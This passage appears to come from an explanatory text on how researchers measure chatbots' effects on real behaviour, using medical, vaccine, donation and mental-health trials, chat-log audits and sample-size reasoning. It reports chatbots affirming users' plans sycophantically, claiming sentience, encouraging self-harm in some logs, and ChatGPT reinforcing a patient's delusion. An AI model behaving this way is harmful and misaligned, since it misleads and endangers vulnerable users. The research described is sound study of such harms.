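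The patients had about a day to use the chatbot before their appointment. They could describe their symptoms and ask questions, and an on-screen reminder said that the chatbot did not replace a doctor. The researchers then looked up the doctors' prescriptions and test orders. After excluding missed appointments, they had records of 11,666 visits to exposed doctors and 6,010 to unexposed ones.

Without access to the chatbot, 87% of visits ended with a prescription and 23% included a diagnostic test. Offering it lowered the prescription rate by 4.6 percentage points and raised the testing rate by 2.7. Spending on medicines fell and spending on tests rose, so total spending stayed about the same.

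These are intention-to-treat effects, which include everyone who received the link. Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had access, a take-up of 17.1%. The ratio estimate from the research on television converts the effect of the offer into an effect of use:

−4.6 / 0.171 = −27 points for prescriptions

2.7 / 0.171 = +16 points for tests

Nobody in the control group could open the link, so these figures are averages for all patients who use the chatbot when a hospital offers it. Those patients were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital than those who ignored the offer. The figures don't apply to Ruth, because everyone in the trial had already decided to see a doctor and she asked a chatbot instead.

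A fall of 27 points is very large for such brief contact. The researchers matched 1,192 exchanges to 956 visits, so most patients asked one question and read one answer. The 27-point estimate also assumes that the invitation had no effect on people who ignored the chatbot. If the invitation alone made them more cautious about medicines and lowered their prescriptions by one point, the effect on users would be 22 points. The 4.6-point estimate is safer because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

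Prescribing also has more room to fall in Chinese outpatient care than in many other systems. Hospitals there earn much of their income from selling drugs, consultations at this hospital last about nine minutes, and patients have no family doctor to explain things beforehand. The same chatbot might have less effect in a country where doctors write fewer prescriptions.

### Matching the advice to the outcomes

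The stored conversations help explain the results. Patients mentioned medicines in 11% of their messages and tests in 9%, but the chatbot brought up each in nearly 60% of its replies. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify whether a reply recommended a treatment or test and whether it included a warning. When the chatbot discussed tests, it recommended them without a warning 94.5% of the time. It recommended antibiotics without a warning in 7.8% of its mentions of them, and traditional Chinese medicine in 3.8%. About nine in ten mentions of either included a warning about side effects, self-medication or something similar.

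Prescriptions then fell, partly because doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics and traditional medicines, while testing rose. If the chatbot had only made patients more reluctant to accept treatment, both prescriptions and testing would probably have fallen. The changes also occurred mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input and were largely absent among those who stressed their own authority. That fits the explanation that patients repeated the chatbot's advice to their doctors.

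The match does not prove that the slant of the advice caused the changes. Doctors reported that patients with access to the chatbot described their symptoms more clearly, and a clearer description might itself lead a doctor to order a test before prescribing. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give half of the patients a chatbot that prepares them just as well but is equally cautious about tests and medicines.

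The records also don't show whether patients were better off. Doctors in China prescribe too many antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been good treatment. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, though this difference could be due to chance. They may have recovered sooner or gone to another hospital. In a survey, they also reported being less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, but only 11% of them responded, compared with 13.5% of the control patients.

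### Effects on other patients

A doctor who repeatedly saw patients who had received AI advice might have started prescribing less to everyone. Control patients would then also have received fewer prescriptions, so the trial would have underestimated the chatbot's effect. Spillovers between villages could have caused the same problem in the study of Rwandan radio.

Chen and colleagues compared the control patients with the patients of unexposed doctors. Neither group had the chatbot, and they differed only in whether their doctors saw other people who had it. The study found no difference between the two groups in prescriptions or testing. The exposed doctors also practised like their colleagues as soon as the trial ended.

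However, the exposed doctors had little to react to, because only about 6% of their patients had consulted the chatbot. About a third of the hospital's outpatients walked in without booking online, half of the rest got the link, and 17% of those used it. Doctors may well adapt when half of their patients arrive with AI advice, but a trial of this size could not detect that.

Some of the effect on patients may have lasted beyond the appointment. In the following months, those who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 points more likely to have a test, though the reduction in prescriptions faded. The researchers randomised appointments rather than people, so a patient could have access to the chatbot for one visit and be in the control group for the next. Any lasting effect would therefore make the two groups more alike and the estimates slightly too small.

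### Trials that recorded behaviour

Other researchers have measured what people did after talking to a chatbot and found smaller changes or none. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities. They contacted people whose comments the moderators had removed for reasons such as insults and threats, and invited them to talk with a chatbot about it. About 12% responded. The researchers assigned the 893 participants to one of five versions of the chatbot or to a control group that agreed to take part but had no conversation.

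Some participants expressed remorse, and about a fifth reflected on their own conduct. But over the next month, the people who had talked to a chatbot did not post significantly less toxic material than the control group, which makes remorse in a conversation weak evidence of a change in behaviour. Both groups had agreed to take part, so volunteers' greater willingness to change can't have distorted the comparison. Participants with a history of hostility were less likely to have a good conversation, which may mean that the chatbots mostly reached people who would have behaved well anyway.

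In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

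The paper's full title states that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour", which is too strong. The trial rules out a large increase in donations, but not a substantial decrease. The confidence intervals imply that the chatbot's effect relative to no advice lies between a fall of about £10, which would be a third of the average donation, and a rise of about £1.

The chatbot might have had little influence partly because it tended to endorse what participants already planned, which gave them little reason to change their plans. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. But when it advised participants and named a sum, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers.

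A much smaller seven-week trial of diet advice had a similar result. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025), every participant used a simple chatbot that commented on their food diary. One group got prewritten comments, another got those comments reworded by a language model, and a third also got counselling from a model about problems such as eating under stress. The trial therefore tested the value of adding a language model, not the value of diet advice.

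The group with counselling moved 3.3 percentage points closer to its calorie goals, compared with 0.6 points for the group with the simple chatbot. That difference could easily be chance. Of 18 comparisons between the groups' diets, one was statistically significant, and about one in 20 would be significant even if the language model had no effect. But with 81 people in three groups, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. Few kinds of diet advice make that much difference, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect.

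### Two vaccine trials

Two trials of chatbots that promote vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers, gave opposite results. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) assigned parents in the United States, Britain and Canada to one of two chatbots, to government health information or to no intervention. Parents given a chatbot or health information had to spend at least three minutes on it.

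Immediately afterwards, parents in all three groups were more willing to vaccinate their child than parents who had received nothing. The increases were 0.53 standard deviations for the written information, 0.48 for a chatbot with its usual style and 0.33 for one with shorter, chattier replies (cancer.fr, 2026). After 45 days, only the written information still had an effect. No group had vaccinated more children (Penn Engineering, *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*, 2026).

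It is less clear how quickly the chatbots' effect faded. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports that the chattier version still had an effect after 15 days among the 1,297 parents in the final analysis. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 930 parents, found that neither chatbot still had an effect after 15 days. It also found that parents who had talked to a chatbot were no more likely to click a link to book a pharmacy appointment.

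The trial's main strength is that it compares the chatbot with written information, which health agencies already publish. But it compares the two when people pay attention to both, so Hovland's point about voluntary exposure applies here too. Parents at home may not spend three minutes on a government web page, and Sehgal acknowledges that a chatbot might hold their attention better.

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, 2025) reports a trial that gave parents in Shanghai and Anhui two weeks of access to a vaccine chatbot. The trial randomised 180 school classes instead of individual parents, so parents in the control group were less likely to hear the chatbot's advice from parents who had access. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents with access had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who got only the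 usual local vaccination campaigns.

Most of that difference was in bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the control group had received the vaccine. Records confirmed that 81% of the parents with access had used the chatbot, so the difference of 5.3 points implies an effect of about 6.5 points on users.

The British and North American parents changed their intentions but not their behaviour. The Chinese parents booked more appointments, although the share willing to vaccinate did not rise relative to the control group. More than 70% had been willing from the start, so the parents may have needed practical information about vaccine types, prices and appointments more than persuasion. Stated intentions were a poor substitute for measured behaviour in both trials. The trials also used different comparison conditions, and nobody knows whether a good leaflet would have produced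 as many bookings in China.

### Trials that relied on people's own reports

Many outcomes people care about, such as their mood or a quarrel with a partner, don't appear in hospital records. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 people in Britain to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

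That figure alone overstates what the advice sessions added, because 59.5% of the control group said the same after a chat about hobbies. The 16-point difference is a better measure, but it still does not show how many people acted differently because of the chatbot, since someone already planning to exercise more can truthfully report having followed advice to exercise.

Discussing a problem temporarily lowered people's well-being, but by the follow-up they were doing no better or worse than the control group. Both groups had talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one. It also couldn't measure the effects of bad advice, because a second AI system checked every reply and replaced those it judged harmful. Without this check, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Researchers have to take such precautions,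 but ordinary users may not have the same protection.

In two other trials, every participant used a chatbot. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They varied whether the chatbot used text or a voice and whether the conversations were personal. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but this might have happened without the chatbot. Those who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and socialised less, and many news reports presented this as evidence of harm.

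The researchers did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, so that result has the same weaknesses as a panel study. The trial also gives little information about people who talk to chatbots for hours, because average use was only about five minutes a day.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had personal information about the user or a memory of earlier conversations, and others had neither. People's feelings of closeness to the chatbot changed over the week whichever version they used. The researchers attribute this mainly to repeated exposure, but panel conditioning could also explain the change, because everyone answered the same questions every day.

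### Waiting lists and mental health

Trials of AI for mental health report the clearest benefits. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and others at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. Half got the chatbot for four weeks and the rest joined a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list.

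More than two-fifths of the improvement with Therabot would therefore probably have happened anyway. The remaining 3.5 points are a substantial effect, but they were measured against a waiting list. People on a waiting list know that help is coming and may put off looking for it elsewhere, which makes a treatment look better than it would compared with their normal alternatives. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations, so the results may not apply to an unsupervised chatbot.

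*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a much larger and longer trial in Mexico of Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot with exercises and a mood diary. The researchers recruited 1,964 women in psychological distress through social media and gave half of them access, while the others waited six months. Access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations and also improved sleep. It made women 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the past month, which is some evidence against the concern that such apps keep people away from therapists.

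Most women stopped using the app long before the trial ended. In the first week 82% used it, but by six months fewer than 10% did, and total use averaged about four hours. The benefits still lasted, perhaps because the women kept up habits they had learned early. To test this, the researchers gave some women six months of access instead of three. These women used the app 39% more but improved no more than the others.

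Women who had stopped using the app were still benefiting, so dividing 0.29 by the 10% who still used it at six months would give an absurd effect of 2.9 standard deviations. Dividing by the 82% who used it in the first week gives about 0.35. Dividing by take-up makes sense only if the researcher counts everyone the exposure could have affected.

The women reported their own symptoms and knew whether they had the app. Those who had it may have felt obliged to report progress, and those on the waiting list may have been disappointed. Neither possibility easily explains benefits that lasted for months after most women had stopped using the app, but the trial can't rule either out. The trial also tested the whole app, so the chatbot's contribution is unknown.

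### Invented patients

Researchers cannot ethically give bad advice to people with pneumonia to study its effects, but they can give healthy people a written case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a trial in which 1,298 people read medical scenarios and had to say what was wrong and what the patient should do. Some participants could consult one of three language models, and the control group could use any source they liked.

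The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These participants chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, and they did no better than the control group on either measure. The trial shows that a model's score on a medical test poorly predicts how well people will do with its help.

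The scenario trial could overstate or understate how often real patients' conversations go wrong. A participant would have to relay Ruth's cough and fever to the chatbot from a written description. Ruth herself could mention other symptoms, such as pain when she breathed in, and would know whether she was getting worse. She would also have a stronger reason to ask a second question. On the other hand, a frightened or feverish person might describe symptoms less clearly than a healthy volunteer who can copy from a text.

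Written cases have a known right answer, which real cases often lack. The hospital in Sichuan, for example, recorded whether patients received antibiotics but not whether they needed them. Trials with written cases can measure whether advice leads people to the right choice, and trials with real patients can measure whether they act on it, but neither alone shows that the advice improved anyone's health.

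### Short follow-up and missing participants

Most of these trials ended within two months, and some lost many participants before then:

| Trial | Last measurement | Missing or excluded by then |
|---|---|---|
| Hou | 2 weeks | 19% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | 5% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, earlier analysis | 45 days | 28% |
| Li and colleagues | 7 weeks | 7% |

A few weeks is enough to detect a change in prescriptions but not most changes in health or relationships. Even a long trial of this size would be far too small to detect effects on rare outcomes such as suicide.

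Dropout undoes random assignment if different kinds of people leave each group. For example, parents who ignored the chatbot's advice might skip the final survey out of embarrassment, which would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it was. This can happen even if the same number of people drop out of each group.

Researchers can test how much dropout could matter by assuming the worst case. If none of the 309 missing parents in the chatbot group of Hou's trial booked a vaccination, the rate in that group would fall from 7.1% to 92 / 1,603 = 5.7%. The control group would match that rate only if 73 of its 324 missing parents, or 23%, had booked, compared with 1.8% of the control parents who answered. That is very unlikely, so dropout probably doesn't explain the result. The same test would be less reassuring for the HPV trial with written information, where the effects were smaller relative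 to the number of people missing.

### Guessing what the researchers want

Parents who have just talked to a chatbot about vaccines can guess why researchers are asking whether they plan to vaccinate their child, and some will give the answer they think the researchers want. Sehgal and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by first asking about intentions at least a week before the conversation, so that parents could not easily compare their two answers.

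Guessing is less of a problem when both groups have a chatbot and don't know how the versions differ. In the British trial, giving the chatbot access to personal information raised the share of people who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Participants had little reason to favour one version, so this small difference is more credible than the 75.6% figure. Guessing is even less likely to affect prescriptions and Reddit posts, because patients don't write their own prescriptions and commenters have little reason to moderate their language for a month to please a researcher.

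### Control groups with their own chatbots

Researchers can decide who gets their chatbot but can't stop the control group from using another one. This is contamination, and it makes a chatbot's effect look smaller. If a share c₁ of the treatment group and a share c₀ of the control group use a chatbot, and using one changes the outcome by b on average, then

intention-to-treat effect = (c₁ − c₀) × b

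Suppose that using a chatbot makes people 10 percentage points more likely to see a doctor. If 80% of the treatment group use one and nobody in the control group does, the groups differ by 8 points. If half of the control group use one too, the difference is only 3 points, and the trial needs about seven times as many people to detect it.

Dividing by c₁ − c₀ corrects for this but gives the effect only on compliers, the people who use a chatbot because the researchers offered it. As chatbots spread, those people become fewer and less typical. In 2023, researchers could recruit many people who had never tried a chatbot, whereas most non-users recruited today would be people who have decided against using one.

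Chen and colleagues reduced contamination by choosing a hospital with mostly rural patients, 44% of whom were farmers, because few of these patients were likely to use AI already. But they had no records of patients' use of other chatbots. If some control patients used one, the 4.6 points understate the effect of AI advice compared with none, but are still a fair estimate of the effect of offering the hospital's own chatbot.

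### Models that no longer exist

Companies replace their models faster than researchers can run and publish trials. Foote and colleagues finished recruiting in April 2024 and published in 2026. Luettgau and colleagues used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. A newer model might give better advice or be more persuasive, and researchers can't tell which from the old trial.

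Some findings are more likely than others to hold for newer models. How hard it is to act on an intention to vaccinate depends on prices, opening hours and family life, which a better model would not change. The fall in prescriptions in Sichuan, however, probably depended on one model's frequent warnings about medicines. Chen and colleagues therefore sent their patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, to compare the advice. Similar replies would make similar effects more plausible, although patients might trust one model more than another. If a future model recommended antibiotics as freely as the model used in Sichuan recommended tests, offering it to patients could raise prescriptions.

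## What chat logs can show about outcomes

Chen and colleagues could connect the fall in prescriptions in Sichuan with the chatbot's warnings about medicines because they had the patients' chat logs. A chat log is the stored text of a person's conversations with a chatbot, including the exact words of the advice, the time it arrived and the person's replies. Researchers who study older media rarely have such records and usually have to rely on people's memories or on which places had access to the medium.

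Ruth's log would show that she already had a fever when she typed her question, so the advice can't have caused her infection, though it may have delayed her treatment. It would also show that she did not mention pain when breathing and that the chatbot told her to wait a week.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her symptoms. The chat log would not show whether she read the whole reply, what her sister told her on the phone, or that she went into hospital. If she also asked a second chatbot, another company has that conversation. The log also ends when she stops writing, and people stop because they have recovered, are too ill to type, or have lost interest.

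### Looking for regret in 1.5 million conversations

Some users come back and report what happened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such reports in 1,499,397 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team wanted to know how often a conversation leads people to false beliefs, to moral judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values.

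A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were plainly about technical work or simple facts, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also assessed whether the distortion had happened. To protect users' privacy, nobody read the conversations.

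For actions, Opus could answer yes only if the text explicitly showed that the user had done something specific because of the AI, and that they either expressed regret or resentment or recognised that the action did not reflect their own judgement. The user also had to link the action to the AI themselves. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" counted, but "I made a terrible decision last week" did not. Plans did not count, and in doubtful cases the answer was "unknown".

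By this rule, about 270 of the conversations (0.018%) contained an action the user regretted. In one typical group, users regretted sending partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted.

The rule for beliefs requires explicit evidence that the conversation led the user to adopt a false belief or become more convinced of one, but it doesn't require regret. Opus found such evidence in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and most of those users still held the belief when the conversation ended. It found no cases of distorted moral judgement, for which the rule does require regret.

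Sharma and colleagues call these rates a likely lower bound, because people may regret an action without telling the chatbot, or may never realise they acted on bad guidance. In a test, the small model also discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Opus judged each conversation on its own, so it might not count a user who complained in a new conversation. Ruth's hospital stay would be missing unless she had returned to say she regretted waiting. Even then, Opus might have classed the reply as ordinary bad advice, which the rule mostly leaves out.

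But a count is a lower bound only if nearly all the cases in it are real. A user who writes "you made me do stupid things" can't observe what they would have done without the chatbot. They may have been about to send an angry message anyway, and it is more comfortable to blame the chatbot. The rule also counts people who regret relying on the chatbot itself, even if nothing else followed. And a message that someone regrets soon after sending it may turn out to have done some good, such as ending a bad relationship.

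Opus can also misread a conversation. When the researchers compared its severity ratings with one person's, using 350 ratings from 50 conversations, the two matched exactly 74% of the time. They had only a handful of known examples of regretted actions to test it on. They argue that a model prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious mistakes while they searched for those examples. This is reasonable evidence against a high rate of false alarms, but not against a low one. Opus rated about 13,000 conversations as having moderate or severe potential to distort actions. If it wrongly found regret in just 1% of those, about 130 of the 270 cases would be false.

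The 0.018% could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of how often Claude led people to do things they regretted. It is an even worse estimate of harm, because much harm involves no regret and people sometimes regret harmless actions. The researchers also did not count cases where users were grateful, such as those who returned to say that Claude had persuaded them to see a doctor just in time. The same method could find these cases by looking for gratitude instead of regret, but the users' claims would be no easier to check.

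User ratings are not a good substitute for evidence of outcomes, because people don't complain about a harm they haven't noticed. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which someone had adopted a false belief received more approval than average, while those in which someone had taken an action they regretted received less.

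### Rare signs and false alarms

Companies can also search logs for signs that a user is in crisis, whether or not the user blames the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gives these estimates:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
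| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the numbers at 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. With 1.2 billion users, the same shares would give 1.8 million and 840,000. But the shares may well have changed since. OpenAI expected its estimates to shift as its methods and users changed, and warned that later figures might not be comparable.

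These figures describe ChatGPT's users but don't show its effect on them, because people may already be in distress when they turn to it. OpenAI also reports that it reduced, by an estimated 65%, the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its guidelines. Fewer users may have come to harm as a result, but the logs show only the change in replies.

Signs this rare are also hard to count. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a sign of psychosis. A classifier, meaning a model that sorts conversations into categories, detects 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of all the others (its specificity). In a million conversations:

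correct flags = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of flags that are correct = 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Only one in 112 flagged conversations contains a real sign of psychosis. A researcher who just counted flags would conclude that about 1% of conversations show psychosis, which is a hundred times the true rate.

If the researcher knows how often the classifier is wrong, a formula can correct the total:

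true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this gives (1.0089% − 1%) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.01%, which is right. But if the researcher believes the false-alarm rate is 0.99% when it is 1%, the answer more than doubles to 0.021%. To measure a false-alarm rate that precisely, people would have to read and label about a million conversations.

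In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a model to search 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. For messages about harm, they kept only matches that the model scored at least 9 out of 10, accepting more missed signs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Two of the researchers then read every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts.

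Reading the flagged messages removes false alarms but does not find the messages the model missed. People often refer to suicide with euphemisms, as Moore and colleagues point out, so the true number could be well above 69. Checking flags by hand is also much harder for a company than for a study of 19 people. In the example above, staff would have to read about 10,000 private conversations for every million, and 99% of those they read would show no sign of psychosis.

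### Replaying a conversation with a different reply

Researchers can restart a chatbot from any point in a conversation, but they can't rerun a person's week to see what would have happened after a different reply. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) restarts chatbots partway through conversations with simulated users.

They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play people with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. These simulated users held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, each up to ten turns long. Another model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The replay then had four steps:

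1. Find the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more.
2. Copy the conversation up to that point into two branches. Keep the original reply in one and put a safer version in the other.
3. Let the simulated user and the chatbot continue both branches for five more turns.
4. Score the chatbot's new replies and compare the branches.

The researchers identified 518 suitable conversations and reported results for 482. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the branch with the safer version. The estimated difference over all five turns was 0.41 points on a ten-point scale, and it did not detectably fade. That is a modest change, given that the replaced replies had all scored at least 7.

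In a companion experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's message just before the bad reply, and the chatbot's answer became less concerning too. If bad replies in real logs partly reflect what users have just written, then users who get bad replies differ from those who get good ones even before the chatbot answers.

Replay avoids that problem because both branches share the same history. The model's scores also agreed with the ratings of 27 doctors about as closely as the doctors agreed with one another (correlations of .49 and .41, respectively).

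The replay measures only the chatbot's later replies, though. Simulated users have no lives outside the chat, so it can't show whether a reply would lead someone to lose a job or call a sister. The doctors rated 80% of the simulated messages as at least broadly plausible, but a plausible message doesn't show what a real patient would have done next. Weilnhammer and colleagues had also told the simulated users to steer the chatbots towards unsafe replies. A real person might have taken the safer reply seriously, in which case the true effect could be larger.

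OpenAI or Anthropic could replay a conversation like Ruth's with a reply that urged her to see a doctor on Monday, use a language model to simulate her response a thousand times, and count how often the simulated Ruth agreed to go. The count would reflect the model's predictions about a 58-year-old woman with a cough. It could not show whether the real Ruth would have gone, or whether the doctor would have recognised the pneumonia.

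In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) turned 18 reported cases of serious harm into 2,160 scenarios and ran them with four language models, for a total of 157,054 turns. Another model labelled 37% of the replies it assessed as "worsens", meaning that they made further harm more likely. But the researchers had generated the users' messages in advance, following clinical descriptions of how each condition progresses, so the simulated users got worse whatever the chatbot wrote. The 37% figure is a judgement about replies that is useful for finding a model's weak points, but it doesn't measure how many people would deteriorate.

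### Donated logs

Researchers can ask users for their chat logs to learn what happened to them. Most of the 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues came through an online survey or a support group, and relatives supplied some of the logs. Journalists had already investigated several of the cases and confirmed events that the users had described to the chatbots, which gave the researchers some evidence of what happened outside the chat.

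In the logs, the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. But every participant had come forward because of harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Without logs from similar people who came to no harm, nobody can tell whether a chatbot that claims to be sentient raises the risk of harm.

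Reverse causation is also possible within a single log. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they otherwise did. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may encourage excessive use, but a user who is falling in love with a chatbot would probably write more anyway.

Collecting logs from people who were not harmed would help, but the choice to donate can itself create a false effect. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a cough, and 1,000 get a poor reply while the rest get a good one. In each group 2% go into hospital, so the quality of the reply makes no difference. Half of the people who got a poor reply and then went into hospital donate their logs, because they are angry, and one in ten of everyone else does. Researchers would receive 108 logs with a poor reply, ten of them (9.3%) from people who went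 into hospital. Among the 900 logs with a good reply, the figure would be 2%, so a poor reply would appear to more than quadruple the risk.

Researchers can largely prevent outcomes from influencing who shares their conversations by recruiting people before those outcomes occur. Someone who agrees in January to share the coming year's conversations can't base that decision on a hospital stay in November. Participants could still withdraw later, and people willing to share their conversations may use chatbots differently from those who aren't.

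### Medical records

Donors' accounts of their health can be vague or mistaken, and medical records would fill some of the gaps. In January 2026, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) described a study with Stanford University that was due to begin later that year. The researchers planned to compare psychiatric patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records.

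Psychiatrists at UCSF treated a woman who became convinced that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes her case. According to UCSF, her chat log shows that ChatGPT told her a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible. But after she urged it to use "magical realism energy", it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". She had no history of psychosis, but she had hardly slept for days, took prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking.

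Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists, describes three ways heavy chatbot use and psychosis could be connected. The use could be a symptom, just as taking a lot of showers is a symptom for one of his patients when becoming manic. It could trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it could make an illness that was already coming start sooner or become more severe.

Dated logs and records can make some of these explanations more or less likely. If a patient stated a delusion before the chatbot did, the chatbot did not originate it, though it may have strengthened it. If records show that the patient had stopped sleeping a week before the long conversations began, the conversations look more like a symptom. But even a complete file on one patient doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, so researchers also need comparable patients who did not use a chatbot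 or who got different replies.

The hospital in Sichuan could match conversations to visits because it ran both the chatbot and the clinic. For ChatGPT or Claude, the logs and the medical records belong to different organisations, and researchers would need each user's consent to combine them. The support group removed names and other identifiers before passing logs to Moore and colleagues, which protected the donors but also prevented anyone from matching the logs to hospital records. An independent body could link the logs to the records before removing the names, but the logs would still contain private details about husbands, colleagues and friends who never consented.

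Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymised data with independent researchers on harmful events and on borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. The borderline cases would provide part of the missing comparison, but researchers would also need to know how many ordinary conversations contained the same kinds of reply.

Unlike most other sources of medical data, linked logs could record everything that influenced the advice a person received, apart from chance. A doctor's advice depends partly on things that never reach the notes, such as how pale the patient looks. A text chatbot's reply depends only on the text it receives, including any stored memories and hidden instructions, and on chance, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a chatbot received exactly the same text in two people's conversations and told one to rest and the other to see a doctor,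 only chance would have decided who got which advice, as in a randomised trial. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group later went into hospital.

Real users almost never send exactly the same text, so researchers would have to group similar conversations and might miss a detail that influenced the reply. They would also need many similar conversations, which is feasible for a common outcome such as a visit to the doctor but much harder for a rare one such as suicide. At the world's average rate, about 90 people in a group of a million users with linked records would die by suicide each year, and many of them would never have mentioned suicide to a chatbot.

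## Detecting rare and severe harms

Ninety suicides a year among a million users are too few to show whether a certain kind of reply slightly raises or lowers the risk. Randomised trials have the same problem, because their power to detect a rare harm depends on how many participants suffer it rather than on the trial's size. Researchers therefore use national death statistics, hospital records and the histories of people who have already come to harm.

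### Trials with millions of participants

Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, and that access to a chatbot raises this to 12, an increase of 20%. The number of people a trial needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀ × (1 − p₀) + p₁ × (1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the risk without access and p₁ is the risk with it. The 1.96 and 0.84 set the same 5% and 80% standards as in the example of the outage. With p₀ = 0.00010 and p₁ = 0.00012,

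n = 7.84 × 0.00022 / 0.00002² ≈ 4.3 million

In groups of that size, researchers would expect about 430 suicides without the chatbot and 516 with it. The difference of 86 deaths is 2.8 times its typical chance variation of about 31 (the square root of 430 + 516). With 10,000 people in each group, they would expect 1 death without the chatbot and 1.2 with it.

Other assumptions give different numbers, but none that a research group could easily recruit:

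| Assumption | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| The chatbot raises the risk by 20% and everyone offered it uses it | 4.3 million |
| The same, but only half of those offered it use it | 16.5 million |
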